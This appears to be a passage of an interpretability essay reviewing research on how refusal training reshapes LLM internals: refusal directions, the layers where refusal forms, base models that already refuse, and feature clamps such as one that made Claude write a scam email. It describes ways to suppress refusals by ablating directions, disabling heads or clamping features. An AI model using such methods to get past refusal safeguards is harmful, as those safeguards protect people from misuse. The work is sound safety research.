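Comparing a model with its own base version is a more direct way to find out what refusal training changes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mainly for Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B). They gave the models true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and copied activations from one run into another to find where a copy changed the model's verdict. In Llama, the maps of these locations for the base and chat versions correlated above 0.98 on all seven datasets. Copying activations from the base model into the chat model also worked, but the reverse often failed, so training had added new representations while leaving the old ones usable.

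The truthfulness direction was very similar before and after training, but the refusal direction was not. A refusal direction from the chat model worked in the base model, while one from the base model had little effect in the chat model.

Statements about cities show that ordinary post-training leaves factual knowledge roughly where it was. These statements aren't dangerous knowledge, but there is no obvious reason for facts about fraud to behave differently unless developers set out to remove them.

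Reblitz-Richardson followed the same contrast through the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7B). For morality, the comparison used three directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, drawn from collections of stories, fables and everyday judgements. For refusal, it used the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the marker just before the reply.

| Comparison in OLMo 3 | Cosine similarity |
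|---|---|
| Moral directions early in pretraining (step 1,000) and at the end of pretraining | 0.869 |
| Moral directions before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |
| Refusal direction in the base model and in the finished model | 0.155 |
| Upper range (95th percentile) for comparable random directions | 0.070 |

Supervised fine-tuning rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, and later stages of training left them there. A simple classifier could separate moral from neutral text perfectly at every checkpoint. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model. This precursor became stable during pretraining but never got closer to the finished model's refusal direction, which suggests that most of that direction formed during post-training.

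However, Reblitz-Richardson measured the moral directions on ordinary words and the refusal direction on a chat marker. Base models are trained on few such markers, so their activations there could differ from a chat model's on almost any subject. Comparing an unrelated distinction at the same marker would show how much of the change is specific to refusal. The result also supports only part of the claim that the model's abilities survive, because moral judgement is a different ability from knowing how to write a scam.

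The marker has little room for information. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main axis of the activations. If ten axes carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the ratio is 10. At the marker it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in the four models tested, compared with more than 33 at ordinary words in three of them. Some of this difference is expected because the marker is the same token in every conversation. Refusal training may therefore have used a position where activations already varied along few axes.

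### How much of the model's moral judgement refusal uses

The causal part of Reblitz-Richardson's study tests what refusal depends on, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. It swaps activations between the two requests, first completely and then only along k moral directions, and measures how much of the full effect remains. With 16 directions, the swap reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The effect on refusal stopped growing by three directions, at about the level that a single harm direction reaches. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly simple harm signal and to use little of the model's wider moral judgement.

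Reblitz-Richardson summarises the pattern with a formula in which the effect on refusal equals the effect on judgement, up to a ceiling of 0.25. This resembles the capped refusal score in the earlier toy model, but it doesn't support the toy model's assumption, because the ceiling limits the gain from including more directions in the test, whereas the toy model's cap limits the gain from strengthening one feature.

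The result is also uncertain. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo 3 refuses few harmful requests, about 17% at the most severe level of one test, so there is little refusal behaviour to explain.

The results differed in Llama 3.1, where Reblitz-Richardson's swap of moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions left it near 75%. In OLMo 3, the same kind of removal stopped the refusals and hardly affected judgement. The evidence on Qwen2.5 was inconclusive, and for GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, it was only correlational. The causal evidence for a narrow harm signal therefore comes only from OLMo 3, and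 the results from Llama 3.1, the closest comparison, contradict it.

### Harm in the middle layers, refusal in the late ones

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studies Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Models like this often refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in a lower-resource language. This difference makes it possible to check whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it and complies anyway.

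The model seems to detect harmful requests in both English and Indian languages. At layer 11, about two-thirds of the way through the network, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, though the signal was weaker in the Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to this direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. Some of that growth is probably unrelated to refusal, because residual-stream activations generally get larger with depth.

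Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction on harmful requests that the model had answered. Adding it at layer 10 on every step of the reply turned 65% of them into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. A separate comparison of layers gave these refusal rates:

| Layer where the researchers added the harm direction | Harmful requests turned into refusals |
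|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

A stronger harm signal helps only if it arrives early enough. Adding the signal once, at layer 10, made a refusal word more likely for a few layers, but the effect disappeared by the output. In this model, the refusal seems to build up while the model writes its reasoning, rather than in a single pass through the network.

The last layer also contained one component that promoted refusal and another that opposed it almost as strongly. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of the opposing component, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. So a model's last layer can both promote and oppose refusal even when no feature is clamped. The researchers found a similar pair in a second model, but that model doesn't write out its reasoning, so they couldn't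 use it to confirm that refusals build up over the reply.

Nguyen and colleagues found late effects in more models. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 in three ways each, keeping the rest of the set-up as similar as they could. In every case, copying activations between harmful and harmless prompts affected refusal most in the late layers. This is weaker evidence for a late decision than it sounds, because a late layer's residual stream contains nearly everything the model has computed about a request, so copying it would have a large effect on almost any behaviour.

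In a comparison of training methods on Llama and Qwen, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both produced a refusal signal that peaked in the middle layers or a little after and then declined. When the training examples included written reasoning about why a request was harmful, the signal rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. So whether refusal is concentrated in a few layers may depend on how developers train the model.

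### Base models that already refuse

Refusal training can't have created the decision step from nothing if the model could already refuse before that training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Gemma 2 (9B), Qwen 1.5 (0.5B) and LLaMA 1 (7B). On average, the base models refused 48% of them, while the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

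In Gemma and Qwen, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and removing it almost eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

This can be consistent with the low similarity in OLMo 3, because a base model may respond to a direction that it seldom produces on its own. Du and colleagues, whose refusal experiments included the same Gemma and Qwen models, found that the direction transfers from chat model to base model but not the other way, which fits this explanation. Training could have connected harmful requests to a response that the base model could already give.

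"Base model" is also a loose term. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included text written by earlier models. LLaMA 1 is a cleaner test because its web text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its replies were short and blunt, and it sometimes claimed not to understand. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. Pythia, another model trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests, according to a check in the comments.

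One reader suggested that the refusals come from the role the prompt gives the model. A base model is likely to produce a refusal when the text casts the speaker as an assistant, and less likely to when the speaker is a henchman. If this is right, part of refusal comes from the assistant character learned in pretraining, and a persona feature could weaken refusal without affecting any step that refusal training added.

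### More than one refusal direction

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as human. Each kind has its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of them is typically 0.4 to 0.6. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, across 11 models, the direction for recognising an impossible question was almost perpendicular to the one for safety refusals.

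This is compatible with a narrow decision step for harmful requests. The directions for refusing help with crime and refusing hate speech had a similarity of 0.92. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited its policies or said it was not human.

*Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a preliminary forum post, reports that the refusal directions for two categories of harm are nearly perpendicular in a Gemma model. The details are unpublished, so the disagreement with the figure of 0.92 is hard to assess.

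Results from Llama are stronger evidence against the narrow view. *There Is More to Refusal* used a test set on which each model had refused half of the harmful requests. Without the direction for refusing help with crime, Gemma refused none of the harmful requests, but Llama 3.1 still refused 42%. The researchers infer that Llama has redundant paths to refusal. Llama's refusals also drew on broad moral content in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, so two methods suggest that refusal is less narrow in Llama than in some other models.

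### Refusal signals that collapse at the end of reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, and applied it to every token of reasoning models' chains of thought. In models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

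Yin and colleagues traced the drop in the refusal signal to a small set of attention heads. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. On their account, the weak models had learned to refuse, and the refusal signal was present until these heads suppressed it just before the response.

The classifier may have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than an intention, because its examples of refusals all came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high readings during the reasoning would show only that the model recognised the harm, and the sharp drop would mean that this information failed to reach the tokens where the model starts its answer. Under both interpretations, the failure occurs at a few markers just before the answer, close to where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal in ordinary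 chat models.

### What a late decision predicts for a clamp

Suppose that refusal does depend on a harm signal along one direction, and that a researcher clamps a feature in an earlier layer. As with the refusal signal earlier, the clamp changes the harm signal through any overlap between the two directions, and rescaling then leaves about 62% of the result. If the clamp adds a vector of about 80 and a harmful request normally produces a harm signal of 10, the results are as follows (these numbers are invented too):

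| Cosine similarity between feature and harm signal | Signal after the clamp | Signal after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 6.2 |
| −0.1 | 2 | 1.2 |

A difference of a few degrees in angle can determine whether the same clamp leaves the harm signal about as strong as before, weakens it or almost erases it. If the decision step is narrow, a feature's name is therefore a poor guide to whether clamping it will stop refusals. This fits the small, scattered successes that Korznikov and colleagues had with unrelated features in Llama.

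Rescaling alone shouldn't reverse a decision. If it reduces the support for refusing and the support for complying by the same factor, their difference shrinks but keeps its sign. In the toy model, a difference of 2.5 in favour of refusing would fall to about 1.55, and the probability of refusal would fall from 0.92 to 0.82. To make the model more likely to comply than refuse, the clamp also has to add support for complying or further reduce support for refusing.

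The late-decision view also predicts that a clamp will change what a model writes more reliably than whether it refuses, because the model could already write about the subject. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature fits this prediction well, since it made the model recommend illegal acts but hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests. A step that checks the request for harm would probably respond little to a change in the model's character. The sarcasm feature fits less well because it also raised compliance.

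Claude's scam email is harder to explain. In Sarvam-30B, a stronger harm signal in the early and middle layers produced more refusals, and setting a scam feature to its natural maximum made Gemma refuse a harmless request. In Gemma and Llama, suppressing harm features also weakened the refusal features. If Claude 3 Sonnet refuses in the same way, turning up a scam feature in its middle layer should have made it refuse more firmly. The scam feature may contribute little to the harm signal, or its effect on the reply may have outweighed a refusal signal that was still active.

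The clamp may also have come too late to strengthen the refusal. Llama 3.1's refusal seems to be determined by layer 16 of 32, and Sarvam-30B's somewhat later. If Claude's refusal was already determined by its middle layer, the clamp could have changed the reply only by competing with that earlier result. Nobody outside Anthropic can check where this happens in Claude.

Some cases don't fit a single decision about whether to refuse, made at the markers. Claude 3.5 Haiku began answering a jailbreak and refused after one sentence, when features for harmful requests in general helped start the refusal. Claude 3 Sonnet condemned its own hateful text while the hatred feature was still clamped. The models seem able to reconsider as they write, so a clamp that prevents refusal at the start may also have to prevent it later in the reply.

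### From a successful clamp to the site of training

Claude wrote a fluent scam email when one feature was clamped, so refusal training must have left its ability to write scams intact, because a clamp can't supply a skill that the rest of the network lacks. But training may have done more than add a step that withholds this ability. It might also have weakened the path from the scam feature to scam text, and a clamp at ten times the feature's natural maximum could be strong enough to make up for that.

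Clamping the same feature in the same model before and after refusal training would help settle the question, but there seems to be no published experiment of this kind. Du and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues come closest, but they transferred refusal directions between versions of a model and did not clamp dictionary features for harmful subjects. Anthropic compared Haiku with its base version and found that only the trained model withheld correct answers from a user with harmful aims, but it did not clamp features in the base version.

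The experiment looks feasible. Du and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries trained on a base model can also reconstruct the activations of its chat version, so researchers could clamp the same scam feature in both. They would raise the clamp step by step and record the lowest strength at which each version writes the scam email in half of its attempts. The difference between the two strengths would measure how much training increased the model's resistance to that feature after the clamped layer.

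The base model would need a prompt that casts it as an assistant. It might still refuse some of the time, so the researchers would also have to count its refusals without a clamp. Random directions of the same length would show how much of any difference comes from the size of the intervention. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 would both suit the experiment, because each has public base and chat versions and public dictionaries. Running it on both would show whether Llama's refusals, which seem to draw on more of the model's moral judgement, are harder to override than Gemma's.
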